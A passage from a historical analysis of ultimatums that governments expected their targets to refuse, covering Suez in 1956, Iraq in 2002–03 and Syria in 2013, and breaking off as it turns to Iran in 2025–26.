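At the second London conference, from 19 to 21 September, the canal users agreed to form an association that had no clear way to make Egypt deal with it. Its declared purposes, as reported in Hansard (1956), included helping "any steps which may lead to a final or provisional solution". The conference kept Britain and France negotiating, but they had not given up the idea of force. During the conference Eden privately outlined possible military measures to Dulles, who reported them to Eisenhower on 22 September. Eisenhower doubted that they would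 be decisive.

### A yes at the United Nations

Britain and France took the dispute to the Security Council soon afterwards. Lloyd and Pineau negotiated in New York with the Egyptian foreign minister, Mahmoud Fawzi, and on 13 October the Council approved six principles for a settlement. Under these principles, passage would be free, Egypt's sovereignty would be respected, and the canal would be run independently of any country's politics. Egypt and the users would agree on the dues, some of the money would go to improving the canal, and Egypt's disputes with the old company would go to arbitration.

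Egypt agreed to these terms. They did not settle who would run the canal, and they were much vaguer than the eighteen-nation plan, which the Soviet Union kept the Council from endorsing. But Lloyd thought he could settle the remaining questions, and nine days later he still estimated that the negotiators could reach a solution within a week.

By then an invasion had become harder to justify. The British and French governments had expected trouble when the canal's foreign pilots left in September, and Eisenhower thought the French were encouraging them to go. Many did leave, but Egypt kept the ships moving with its own pilots and foreign replacements. The delay helped to restrain Britain and France partly because Egypt ran the canal better than they, Eisenhower or Dulles had expected.

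### Three days at Sèvres

On 14 October, the day after the Council's vote, two French visitors brought Eden another plan. Avi Shlaim's *The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956* (1997) uses British, French and Israeli sources to reconstruct what followed. General Maurice Challe proposed that Israel attack the Egyptian army in Sinai and threaten the canal. Britain and France would then intervene, supposedly to separate the two armies and protect shipping. Eden liked the idea but did not want to be seen inviting Israel to attack. Anthony Nutting, a junior minister who was there and opposed the plan, later wrote that Eden could hardly contain his glee.

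The three governments met secretly at a villa in Sèvres, near Paris, from 22 to 24 October. Lloyd went reluctantly. He told the others about the progress with Fawzi, but admitted that leaving Nasser in power was an important drawback of a compromise.

Under Lloyd's first terms, Israel would fight alone for about 72 hours while Britain and France posed as peacemakers. The Israeli prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, objected to this role. He feared that Egyptian aircraft would bomb Tel Aviv before the Royal Air Force attacked their bases. After some bargaining, Eden agreed that British and French aircraft would go into action within 36 hours of the Israeli attack, and France promised to station fighters in Israel until then.

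The protocol the three delegations signed on 24 October sets out the schedule. Israel would attack on the evening of the 29th. On the 30th Britain and France would send "appeals" to both sides, a word chosen to spare Israel the embarrassment of an ultimatum. Both sides would have to stop fighting and withdraw ten miles from the canal, but Egypt would also have to let British and French troops occupy key positions along it. If either government did not agree within twelve hours, Britain and France would intervene. They would attack Egyptian forces early on the 31st.

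Shlaim says the occupation demand was meant to ensure that Egypt could not accept. Britain had begun an earlier "temporary" occupation of Egypt in 1882, and its last troops had left only that June. The schedule supports him, since it already gave the hour of the attack six days before Egypt received the demand. On the first day at Sèvres, General Moshe Dayan, the Israeli chief of staff, had proposed bombing Egypt's airfields after the "expected rejection" of an ultimatum.

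Another clause freed Israel from its own conditions if Egypt refused. Israel had a strong interest in Egypt refusing, because acceptance would have obliged Israel to stop fighting. The ten-mile rule also required much less of Israel than of Egypt. Dayan planned to drop paratroopers at the Mitla Pass, about thirty miles from the canal, so they could have advanced another twenty miles and still complied.

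### The ultimatum of 30 October

Israel attacked as planned. Britain and France delivered their demands the next afternoon, naming Port Said, Ismailia and Suez as the places they wanted to occupy. The demands met George's definition of an ultimatum, whatever the signatories called them. Israel accepted and Egypt refused. Britain and France began bombing Egypt on 31 October. Their paratroopers landed on 5 November, and the main force followed a day later.

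The limit set at Sèvres gave Egypt only twelve hours to consider a partial occupation of its country, because the allies could not wait much longer without breaking their promise to protect Israeli cities. As with the Austro-Hungarian note of July 1914, a longer discussion would have endangered a war that the governments had already planned.

The evidence of intent is unusually strong. Eden denied until his death that he had known about the Israeli attack in advance. He had the British copy of the protocol destroyed and sent two officials back to Paris to ask the French and Israelis to destroy theirs. The French copy disappeared, but Ben-Gurion kept his, and in 1996 a BBC documentary team got permission to copy it.

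### Two expected refusals

The Users' Association and the October ultimatum both rested on the belief that Nasser would refuse. Dulles wanted Nasser's refusal to lead to something other than fighting, such as sending ships round Africa, a loan or another meeting. At Sèvres, Britain, France and Israel planned to use the refusal only to let the bombing start on time.

The Users' Association and the ultimatum would also have had different results if Nasser had unexpectedly accepted them. If he had accepted the Users' Association, Eisenhower and Dulles would have had a working canal and no war. Britain and France would have been less pleased, because Nasser would have kept his position and perhaps his prestige. If he had accepted the ultimatum, Britain and France would have occupied the canal without a battle and might have humiliated him badly enough to bring him down. But Eden would have had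 no excuse for the air attack, and Ben-Gurion would have had to give up the western shore of the Gulf of Aqaba, which the protocol said Israeli forces would occupy.

In September it was not always clear whether a proposal served to delay war or to prepare for it. Eden hoped that Nasser's answer to Menzies would prepare the way for military action, while Dulles hoped that the same talks would make it harder. Both could support the mission because its terms did not specify what would happen if Nasser refused. A third party can use a proposal in this way to restrain its allies, who agree to wait for the reply and may have less support for using force by the time it arrives. The allies may still find another route to war, particularly if they stop telling the third party what they are doing.

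### Did Dulles deceive his allies?

Some historians blame the collapse of the alliance on Dulles's deceit. They say he repeatedly offered plans that seemed to bring American support closer, then withdrew that support each time, which drove Britain and France into secret dealings with Israel. Lucas argues against looking for a single culprit.

The Americans were fairly open about their opposition to force. Eisenhower wrote in his *Message From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Eden* of 2 September that his and Eden's views diverged "from this point onward", and that American opinion flatly rejected the thought of using force. He said there should be no military action until they had fully explored what the United Nations could do. Five days later Dulles refused to promise help against an amendment on the use of force. After this, Eden can hardly have believed that Washington would support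 an attack merely because Nasser had rejected Menzies's proposals.

The charge is stronger about Dulles's purpose. He did not tell the British that he expected the talks to trap them, or that he and Eisenhower hoped the delay would make them "unmount". The vague wording of Eden's speech also let him present the Users' Association as tougher than Dulles intended. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Dulles told Eisenhower on 10 September that he thought the allies would follow the American line rather than use force. He said the French might be upset about newspaper stories that Washington had never expected the eighteen-nation plan to succeed and had another one ready. He denied that American diplomats felt this way, although he had handed the British another plan the day before.

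It is harder to blame him for Sèvres. The French had been working closely with the Israelis for their own reasons, and Eden adopted Challe's plan just after Egypt had accepted the six principles. That week he faced the prospect of a settlement that left Nasser in power. The earlier delays had deprived him of an open pretext for war, but they did not force him to invent a secret one when Lloyd believed a settlement was close.

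Dulles's defenders can reply that the delays achieved their aim by carrying Britain and France past the best moment for an invasion. The date of 10 September supports this, since Eden had said his military plans could not stay undecided for much longer. Shlaim writes that by early October the allies seemed likely to abandon those plans for lack of an excuse. At Sèvres the French warned that winter was coming and that opposition was growing in Eden's cabinet and in the country.

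Eisenhower made a similar claim in public. In his address of 31 October, reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Sinai-Suez Campaign*, he said that some allies had urged an immediate use of force in July and that American wishes had prevailed "through a long succession of conferences and negotiations". The private transcripts support this account, although he gave it after the policy had failed and a few days before an election.

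Despite the delay, the landings were a military success, but Britain stopped them within two days, mainly because of American pressure. British and French forces left Egypt in December, and Israeli forces withdrew the following March. That month Egypt drafted a declaration on how it would run the canal, which it had never given up. According to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Egypt*, the draft began by promising to put into effect the six principles of 13 October.

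## Iraq, 2002 to 2003: conditions, inspections and a military timetable

At Suez the Americans had tried to hold back the British. In 2002 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, wanted to stop the United States from attacking Iraq on its own, so he suggested an ultimatum. Iraq would have to readmit the United Nations weapons inspectors, who had left in December 1998, or face the consequences. The Security Council turned this into a series of conditions with dates. Iraq met the first few on time, but the American armed forces had a shorter timetable.

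Britain's Iraq Inquiry (2016), often called the Chilcot inquiry, quotes many private notes and telephone records from these months. They are a much better guide to the British government's expectations than to the Iraqi government's.

### An ultimatum about inspectors

President George W. Bush decided at the end of 2001 to seek regime change in Iraq. Lawyers consistently advised British ministers that they could not share this aim. In March 2002 the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, therefore proposed an ultimatum about inspectors, which would let Britain work with the United States while aiming only at disarmament. Tony Blair put the idea to Bush in April, but Bush did not take it up until September.

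In a note to Bush of 28 July, Blair wrote that the Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein, was unlikely to let the inspectors return, and that the UN offered the simplest way to define a "casus belli", or grounds for war. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, Sir Richard Dearlove, had reported in February that Washington was considering an ultimatum that set the bar "so high that Saddam Hussein would be unable to comply". He reported much the same in July, after talks with Bush's national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice.

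Dearlove's reports suggest that some American officials wanted a pretext for war, but they are second-hand and date from before Bush agreed to go to the UN. In his note, Blair put more emphasis on gaining support, because he hoped the ultimatum would build a coalition.

Bush challenged the UN to act in a speech on 12 September. Four days later Iraq agreed to readmit the inspectors "without conditions". The American and British governments said the existing inspection rules, from 1999, were too weak and pressed for a tougher resolution. This was Schelling's second mile, a further demand made after the first is met, although Iraq's record of obstructing inspectors gave the two governments a reason to make it.

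### Resolution 1441

The Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002. In it, the Council declared that Iraq was already in "material breach" of its disarmament obligations and offered it "a final opportunity to comply" (full text in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations*, 2002). The table compares the resolution's time limits with the dates in the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* (2002) and the Iraq Inquiry's report.

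| Step | Time limit | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq confirms that it will comply | 7 days after notification | 13 November |
| Iraq declares all its weapons programmes | 30 days (8 December) | 7 December |
| Inspections resume | 45 days (23 December) | 27 November |
| Inspectors update the Council | 60 days after that | Due 26 January |

The resolution set no other dates. If the inspectors reported that Iraq was interfering with their work or failing to disarm, the Council would meet at once to "consider the situation". The Council also recalled in the resolution that it had repeatedly warned Iraq of "serious consequences".

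Everyone who spoke about "automaticity" after the vote agreed that there was none, meaning that a breach would not by itself authorise war, but they disagreed about what would. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said that if the Council failed to act decisively, the resolution did not stop any state from enforcing earlier UN resolutions itself. The British ambassador, Sir Jeremy Greenstock, said the matter would return to the Council for discussion. The French ambassador expected the Council to decide on a course of action, and Mexico's insisted that force would need its prior, explicit authorisation. The Irish ambassador, Richard Ryan, said the resolution was about disarmament, not war (UN News, 2002).

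The difference between a discussion and a decision mattered because a decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The Iraq Inquiry found that the drafters had used ambiguous wording to win over France and Russia. The wording left unclear how serious a breach had to be, who would judge it, and whether the use of force required a second resolution.

The conditions were vague even about what counted as a breach. Under the resolution, false statements in the declaration "and" a failure to cooperate would constitute a further material breach. The UN's press summary left out the failure to cooperate, so in that version a false statement alone was enough.

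The British government's chief legal adviser, Lord Goldsmith, wrote in a draft opinion of 14 January 2003 that resolution 1441 did not by itself authorise force. By 27 February he thought there was a "reasonable case" that the resolution could revive the Council's 1990 authorisation for the war over Kuwait. That argument would require strong evidence that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity, and he still considered a second resolution the safest course.

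### The military timetable

Iraq maintained that it had no banned weapons. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers, judged that Iraq had made "no serious attempt" in its December declaration to answer the inspectors' old questions. According to a memoir by Douglas Feith, a Pentagon official, Bush told his National Security Council on 18 December, three weeks after the inspectors had resumed work, that he now had what he needed to show Americans that Saddam would not disarm.

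On 30 December Straw suggested to the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, that they prepare a plan to postpone military action, because inspections and the threat of force were together containing Saddam. Straw still thought a peaceful outcome was more likely than war, but by 4 January Blair had concluded that war was likely.

On 23 January Blair learned that American forces would be ready in mid-February. The next day he asked Bush to give the inspectors until the end of March or early April. When the two met on 31 January, it was clear that the campaign could begin around 10 March. Blair accepted this timetable, and Bush agreed to seek a second resolution to help him. Blair had already committed a British division with three combat brigades.

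Until mid-February the United States lost little by letting the inspectors work, since its own forces were not ready. After that, delay meant keeping a large army idle in the region. Straw told the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, on 6 March that the build-up "could not be maintained for ever". Blair wrote in his memoir that American and British commanders feared Saddam would use any extra time to prepare, perhaps to burn the oilfields or attack Israel. Withdrawing the troops without a clear Iraqi surrender would probably also have looked like a retreat.

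But the troops do not fully explain the date. Blair told President Ricardo Lagos of Chile on 6 March that the Americans would go ahead without the UN if anyone asked them to wait until April or May. This shows that Bush was unwilling to wait that long, not that his army was unable to. The Inquiry concluded that his administration alone had decided the timing.

### What the inspectors found

Meanwhile, the inspections weakened the case for war. According to openDemocracy's *Did Blair promise Bush support for regime change in March 2002*, the inspectors carried out more than 900 inspections at over 500 sites. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, the UN inspectorate, told the Iraq Inquiry in 2010 that Iraq had never denied them access.

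Blix reported to the Security Council on 14 February that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction. He said that some items Iraq had not accounted for might not exist, but that Iraq had to provide evidence instead of belittling the questions. On 7 March he said that Iraq had been taking more initiatives since the end of January, but that this was not the "immediate" cooperation the Council had demanded. He expected the remaining tasks to take months. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported no sign that Iraq had resumed nuclear work.

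In December, Blair had been "cautiously optimistic" that the inspectors would find proof. His government had agreed to wait and had expected events to strengthen its case, but they weakened it, as had happened with the canal pilots in 1956. Neither British ministers nor the Joint Intelligence Committee ever examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons.

### The 17 March deadline

On 24 February Britain, the United States and Spain proposed a second resolution. The draft, which CBS News printed, stated that Iraq's declaration contained false statements and omissions, and that Iraq had failed to comply with resolution 1441. It attracted little support. France, Germany and Russia wanted the inspections to continue, and announced on 5 March that they would not let a resolution authorising force pass.

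The three sponsors added a deadline on 7 March. Under the new version, Iraq would have failed to take its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by 17 March that Iraq was cooperating fully. This shifted the burden because, if the resolution had passed, either the United States or Britain could have used its veto as a permanent member to block a finding that Iraq had complied.

Blair admitted to Bush that ten days were too few for Iraq to disarm, but he thought them enough to show whether Saddam had changed his mind. Blair did not expect that he had. On 20 February he had told Blix that he wanted to offer the Americans a deadline with tests of compliance. According to the record of the conversation, neither Blair nor the Americans thought Saddam would cooperate, but "we needed to keep the international community together." Blix replied that even 15 April would be too early, and that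 it would be absurd if 250,000 men invaded and found very little.

This is strong contemporary evidence that the demand was expected to be refused, and of why it was made. Blair wanted support, above all in his own parliament, where 199 members had voted on 26 February that the case for war was unproven. He believed that nine votes in the Security Council would give him "a fighting chance" in the House of Commons even if France and Russia used their vetoes. Bush told him on 10 March that the second resolution was "for the benefit of Great Britain".

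### Six tests in ten days

The Americans counted seven certain votes. To win over Chile and Mexico, Blair decided on 8 March to propose a short extension and a list of tests. Chile's president, Ricardo Lagos, had suggested benchmarks a week earlier. According to the Iraq Inquiry, he thought the proposal worth exploring but wanted more time. The table lists the tests as Blair's adviser Sir David Manning sent them to Rice on 10 March, alongside what the inspectors had reported or later emerged.

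| Test | Position in March 2003 or later |
|---|---|
| Saddam admits in public, in Arabic, that Iraq hid banned weapons in the past, and announces that it has given them up and will cooperate | He made no such statement |
| Iraq makes at least 30 scientists available for interview abroad | Inspectors had requested 40 interviews and held 15 on their own terms |
| Iraq surrenders its remaining anthrax and the means to make it, and accounts for past stocks | Inspectors had no confirmed finds of banned weapons |
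| Iraq surrenders its mobile biological laboratories | Britain withdrew intelligence about them in October 2004 |
| Iraq destroys all its Al Samoud 2 missiles | It had destroyed 52 |
| Iraq explains the purpose of its drones | Inspectors were examining one it had not declared |

Blix helped with the wording of Britain's six tests, but reminded Greenstock that UNMOVIC still had no clear evidence that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Iraq could probably have met the test on missiles, and might have managed the interviews. But it could not surrender laboratories it did not have, and truthfully denying that it had them would have looked like a refusal. Blair wrote in his memoir that the tests, especially the interviews, would have "flushed out the regime". Almost no one seems to have expected Iraq to pass all six in the ten days Britain proposed.

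Britain showed the list to other Council members on the evening of 12 March. Greenstock reported the next day that it had won no support. Several governments objected that the draft resolution still seemed to authorise force, and some wanted to wait for UNMOVIC's own list of key tasks, due early the following week.

Chile prepared an alternative under which, as Blix later described it, Saddam could write a letter instead of making a humiliating speech on television, Iraq would have a deadline of three weeks or 30 days, and the Council would judge the result together. On 14 March, the French president, Jacques Chirac, told Blair that France would consider shortening the 120 days envisaged in UNMOVIC's programme. Lagos told Blair the same day that he would not pursue his own ideas further unless Blair or Bush asked him to.

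By then Blair had stopped expecting an agreement. In a television interview on 10 March, Chirac had said that France would vote no "regardless of the circumstances", but also that war would become inevitable if the inspectors reported that they could not do their job. Blair thought this "gave some cover" for ending the effort at the UN. On 12 March, the day Britain circulated the tests, he told Bush they should go on seeking a compromise although he knew they would not get one, and that he would publicly blame France. The next day he told his cabinet that the outcome remained open. Britain had first proposed the tests to win votes, but Blair was now using them mainly to make France look responsible for the end of the talks.

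### Forty-eight hours

On 13 March Blair and Bush discussed a plan to withdraw the resolution on 17 March, after which Bush would give Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq. American forces would not attack until the House of Commons had voted on the 18th. On the 17th Greenstock announced that the Council would not vote on the resolution, and Bush issued his ultimatum.

It was a new demand. Straw had told Annan on 6 March that if Saddam did what the UN asked, "he could stay". Now nothing Iraq did about weapons or inspectors would be enough. The Americans and British had good reason to expect a refusal, because the Russian foreign minister had told Straw on 4 March that Russia had already failed to persuade Saddam to go. As at Sèvres, the governments had planned the ultimatum several days ahead as a step towards war. But in this case, acceptance would have given Bush the change of regime he had wanted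 since 2001.

The House of Commons approved the use of force by 412 votes to 149. On 19 March, most members of the Security Council, with UNMOVIC's list of twelve key tasks in front of them, argued that Iraq could still be disarmed peacefully. American troops crossed into Iraq early the next morning. The occupying forces found no significant stocks of banned weapons.

### Was the demand just?

Much writing on just war starts from the crime of aggression, which the philosopher Michael Walzer identified as an attack or the threat of an imminent one. Walzer thought aggression was wrong because it forces people to choose between their rights and their lives. An ultimatum forces the same choice, which is one reason Dolan wants states to justify an ultimatum as they would an attack. He argues that if they cannot, they weaken any later claim to be fighting a just war. He names the American demand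 for regime change in Iraq as one of the ultimatums that led to war.

The demands of November and March need to be judged separately. In November the Council had a plausible just cause, because it was enforcing obligations that Iraq had accepted after the war over Kuwait, and all fifteen members agreed that Iraq had broken them. The demand also left Iraq a peaceful way out, at least formally.

The demand of 17 March is much harder to defend. The Council had never asked Saddam to leave, and the British government's legal advice was that regime change was not a lawful aim. Dolan also requires necessity, but the Iraq Inquiry concluded that war was not yet a last resort because diplomatic options remained. On proportionality, the Joint Intelligence Committee had warned that an invasion would increase the threat from Al Qaida. The Committee had also judged that Iraq would need at least five years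 after sanctions ended to produce enough material for a nuclear weapon.

Defenders of the policy can reply that without a credible threat there would have been no inspections to interrupt. The record supports them well. Iraq refused to readmit inspectors for almost three years after the Council created UNMOVIC in December 1999, and British intelligence judged in 2000 that Saddam felt "little pressure" to negotiate. He gave way four days after Bush's speech. Annan also credited Arab governments with persuading him, but they did so while the United States was threatening Iraq. The extra cooperation that Blix reported from late January came as the troops gathered. The inspections that France and Germany wanted to continue depended partly on a military deployment to which they had not contributed.

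This reply justifies making the threat and perhaps sending the troops, but not attacking while the threat was working, or replacing a demand that Iraq was partly meeting with one that Saddam was almost certain to reject. A defender could answer that the troops could not stay for the months Blix needed, and that Saddam would have stopped cooperating once they left. He might have, but Bush refused even the three weeks or 30 days in Chile's proposal, so nobody found out whether a smaller force or a longer deployment could have kept the inspectors at work.

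Under Dolan's argument, Iraq also had a duty not to reject a just demand. Its declaration left old questions unanswered, and years of deception had given other governments reason to doubt its denials. Saddam therefore bears some responsibility for doing so little to meet the November demand. It is much harder to argue that he had a duty to give up power within 48 hours, because the Security Council had never asked him to.

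## Syria, 2013: a condition expected to be refused, and accepted

Saddam rejected Bush's last demand in 2003, as nearly everyone had expected. On 9 September 2013, the American secretary of state, John Kerry, named a condition for calling off an attack on Syria and immediately added that Syria would not meet it. Russia took up the idea the same day, Syria welcomed it, and the United States ended up negotiating the details.

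### A threat without the votes

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held district outside Damascus. The American government put the death toll at more than 1,400 and blamed President Bashar al-Assad, whose government denied responsibility. President Barack Obama had said a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a red line, and he now prepared to strike. But on 29 August the British House of Commons voted against joining the strike, and two days later Obama announced he would ask Congress for authority first.

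The outcome in Congress was uncertain and did not look good for Obama. At the State Department's briefing on 9 September, reprinted by ENEWSPF (2013), reporters pointed out that a new Pew poll had found 63 percent of Americans opposed to military action. Mike Rogers, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, had said the administration had not made its case. Marie Harf, the department's spokeswoman, answered that members would be persuaded as they heard the classified evidence, and that America's credibility with Iran, Hezbollah and North Korea was at stake. Obama therefore faced an audience cost if he backed down, which Congress might force him to do.

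### One week to hand over everything

Kerry was in London that morning, trying to win support for a strike. A CBS reporter asked whether Assad's government could do or offer anything to stop an attack. According to the transcript in Vote Smart's *Remarks with United Kingdom Foreign Secretary Hague*, Kerry said Assad could turn over "every single bit of his chemical weapons" within a week and allow a full accounting. "But he isn't about to do it, and it can't be done, obviously," he added, and went on to the reporter's other question.

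Kerry clearly expected a refusal, and he set a time limit that he thought nobody could meet. He may have wanted to show sceptical voters that Assad had a way out, which would make this a full example of a demand expected to be refused. But he was answering an unexpected question and may have had no purpose beyond answering it. His department was pressing Congress to vote quickly, so he does not seem to have wanted more time.

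Russia and Syria had much more to gain from a delay. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced that he would urge Syria to accept, and the Syrian foreign minister, who was meeting him, welcomed the proposal. Harf insisted that Kerry had been "speaking rhetorically" about something very unlikely. She called the Russian reply "yet another stalling tactic" but promised that the administration would take a hard look at it.

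Harf agreed that Assad still had to be held accountable for 21 August whatever happened to his stockpile. This was Schelling's problem of assurances, since Syria could not be sure that giving up the weapons would prevent the attack. Obama partly resolved it the next evening by telling the country that he had asked congressional leaders to postpone the vote.

### Had the two governments discussed it before?

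Some evidence suggests that Washington and Moscow had already discussed the idea, which would make Kerry's remark look less accidental. Obama said in television interviews on the evening of 9 September that he had discussed international control of the weapons with President Vladimir Putin. Harf told reporters that the United States had "long discussed chemical weapons with the Russians".

The agreement that Kerry and Lavrov reached in Geneva five days later also suggests earlier work. The OPCW's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) mentions a shared assessment of Syria's stocks and a "universal matrix" for planning their destruction, which the two countries' national security councils had developed together. It would have been hard to produce both from nothing in five days. In Vote Smart's *Remarks at the United Nations Security Council*, Kerry later thanked Lavrov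 for cooperation "beginning before Geneva", but he could have meant the few days between London and Geneva.

None of this shows that anyone had agreed to offer Assad a way to avoid a strike. A New York Times story from 9 September, archived by News Sniffer, described the reactions to Kerry as the first possible point of agreement on the weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) called Russian support "hard to imagine even a week ago".

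Harf's account of Kerry's intentions is not fully reliable, because she was in Washington while he was travelling. She knew that he had spoken to Lavrov that day, but was not sure when. Still, if Kerry had been launching an agreed plan, it is unlikely that he would have called it impossible or that his department would have spent the afternoon accusing Russia of stalling. The two governments had probably discussed how to secure the weapons, and Kerry then improvised the link to the strike. Lavrov recognised the idea and used it.

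### From one week to nine months

The Geneva framework of 14 September turned Kerry's single condition into a staged conditional demand. The table compares its target dates with what happened.

| Step | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Syria lists its weapons and sites | Within a week | Syria submitted the list on time |
| Inspectors make first visits to declared sites | By November | They reached all but two, which were too dangerous |
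| Syria destroys production and mixing equipment | By November | Inspectors confirmed this on 31 October |
| All weapons material and equipment is gone | First half of 2014 | The last declared chemicals left on 23 June, but their destruction took longer |

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate that enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, added intermediate deadlines. Syria was to ship out its most dangerous chemicals by 31 December 2013 and most of the others by 5 February 2014. It missed both deadlines, and the first shipment left in January. Ships eventually carried away about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. An American vessel neutralised the most dangerous at sea by August 2014, and commercial plants abroad dealt with the rest.

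The threat behind the stages also changed, from the American attack Kerry had been talking about to action by the UN Security Council. Under the framework, the Council "should impose measures under Chapter VII" of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force, if Syria failed to comply or anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. Resolution 2118, adopted on 27 September, made the obligations binding but left any punishment to a further vote, which Russia, Assad's ally, could veto. The wording avoided a repeat of the quarrel over whether an Iraqi breach had automatically authorised force, but it also made punishment unlikely. In February 2017, Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks in Syria.

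### The trouble with a yes

A government that expects a refusal may have no plan for an acceptance. The Obama administration could have disowned Kerry's offer, but two Democratic senators, Heidi Heitkamp and Joe Manchin, were already proposing to give Syria 45 days to surrender its weapons. It could also have held Syria to a single week, but the condition would then have looked like a pretext. Nobody could carry out the demand in a week, so it lay outside the range of possible settlements until it was spread over nine months, which turned out to be feasible.

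The framework gave the Syrian government "primary responsibility" for the inspectors' security. The United States wanted a transitional government to replace Assad's, but once it accepted the deal, it needed his army to keep control of the weapons sites and the roads to the coast until the middle of 2014.

The agreement also did little about the rest of the war, in which, by Kerry's estimate, about 100,000 people had already died. The conventional fighting continued for another eleven years. When the Council adopted the resolution, UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon warned that banning one kind of weapon did not permit the use of others, according to a United Nations press release.

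Assad's reasons for agreeing are not obvious. Kerry had also promised an "unbelievably small" attack at the London press conference, and if Assad believed him, he might well have preferred a strike to losing the whole arsenal. The Arms Control Association argued at the time that the weapons had become an enormous liability, because Assad could not use them again and could escape a strike only by giving them up. He may also have doubted that an attack would stay small, or found it hard to refuse Russia.

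Alternatively, Assad may never have intended to give up everything. Partial compliance would have let him avoid the strike and keep some of the means to use chemical weapons. The later discoveries fit this explanation, although they do not show what he had decided in September 2013.

### The strike

Congress never voted, and the United States never attacked Syria over Ghouta. For Assad and Russia this was a clear success. It is harder to say how much Kerry's condition contributed. If Congress had voted no, Obama might have dropped the strike anyway and suffered more political damage. The agreement let him stop without a defeat and claim that his threat had worked. In his *Statement on the Framework Agreement Between Russia and the United States*, Obama called the agreement an "important, concrete step".

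The threat affected the result. Harf said repeatedly on 9 September that Russia and Syria were discussing the weapons only because of it. She had an interest in saying so, but Assad had ignored years of requests to declare his stocks. AP (2026) reports that Syria joined the OPCW to avoid airstrikes.

The 2013 agreement did not settle the dispute over chemical attacks. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) reports that the Syrian government used sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and that chlorine was used in Douma in April 2018. President Donald Trump ordered airstrikes after each attack without first asking Congress. The agreement had put off an American attack for about three and a half years. During that time Assad's position improved, because Russian aircraft joined the war on his side in 2015. The Americans then had to plan around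 Russian forces that had not been there when Obama made his threat.

### The weapons

The agreement removed far more of Syria's chemical weapons program than the strike it replaced could have. The OPCW confirmed the destruction of every chemical that Syria declared and shipped out in 2014, and of all 27 declared production facilities. Kerry had said only that a strike would reduce Assad's ability to deliver chemical weapons, and bombing the stocks could have released the chemicals.

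The disarmament failed by Kerry's standard of "every single bit". The attack on Khan Shaykhun used sarin that Syria had either hidden or made after it claimed to have given up its programme. Douma is weaker evidence of hidden stocks because a state can legally own chlorine for civilian uses, though using it as a weapon still broke the convention.

The inspectors doubted Syria's declaration from the start. Between 2014 and May 2026, they raised 26 issues with it and resolved only seven, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions.

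Partial compliance was difficult to punish. An open refusal in 2013 would have revived the threat of a strike, but gaps in Syria's declaration led only to more questions. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this. The following April the organisation's members suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote. This penalty was much milder than the missile strikes Assad had once faced over the same weapons, and he could easily tolerate it.

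Russia's representative gave a different explanation for the long dispute, telling the Security Council in September 2026 that OPCW staff had artificially dragged out the process for more than ten years to keep up pressure on Syria (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026). But by then the inspectors had found some of the missing weapons.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government invited OPCW inspectors to look further. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information about more than 100 others that might have been involved in chemical weapons activities. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 of them and found traces of chemical warfare agents in buried barrels. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before the inspectors could examine them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

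The largest find came that May. Syrian and OPCW teams located more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, along with sarin ingredients and mixing equipment, according to The National's *Syria finds remnants of Assad's chemical weapons* (2026). Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta and that the bombs matched those used at Khan Shaykhun.

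Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Analyzing 34 Sealed Boxes of Documents Handed Over from Syria* quotes a British diplomat telling the Security Council that the find proved "unequivocally" that Assad had lied about having no active programme after 2014. The find shows that the declaration was false, but it doesn't prove that the programme was still active, because Syria could have made these munitions before 2013 and kept them. The attack on Khan Shaykhun is better evidence that the programme remained active.

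In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to include another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents, and empty munitions. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014. In early November, according to the Syrian state news agency SANA, a team identified more equipment, probably for producing or using chemical weapons. Later that month a Syrian delegation in The Hague asked for a timetable for completing the inspections and destruction, as Arab News' *Syria outlines efforts to tackle Assad chemical weapons legacy at OPCW meeting* reports.

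## Iran, 2025 to 2026: deadlines that were extended again and again

Syria could miss its deadlines at little risk, because Russia could veto any punishment in the Security Council. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, a veto could restore sanctions instead of blocking them. If a party to the agreement complained that Iran was breaking it, the UN's old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. This "snapback" procedure was due to lapse on 18 October 2025. Britain, France and Germany started it on 28 August, but offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran met three conditions.

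### Six more months, on three conditions

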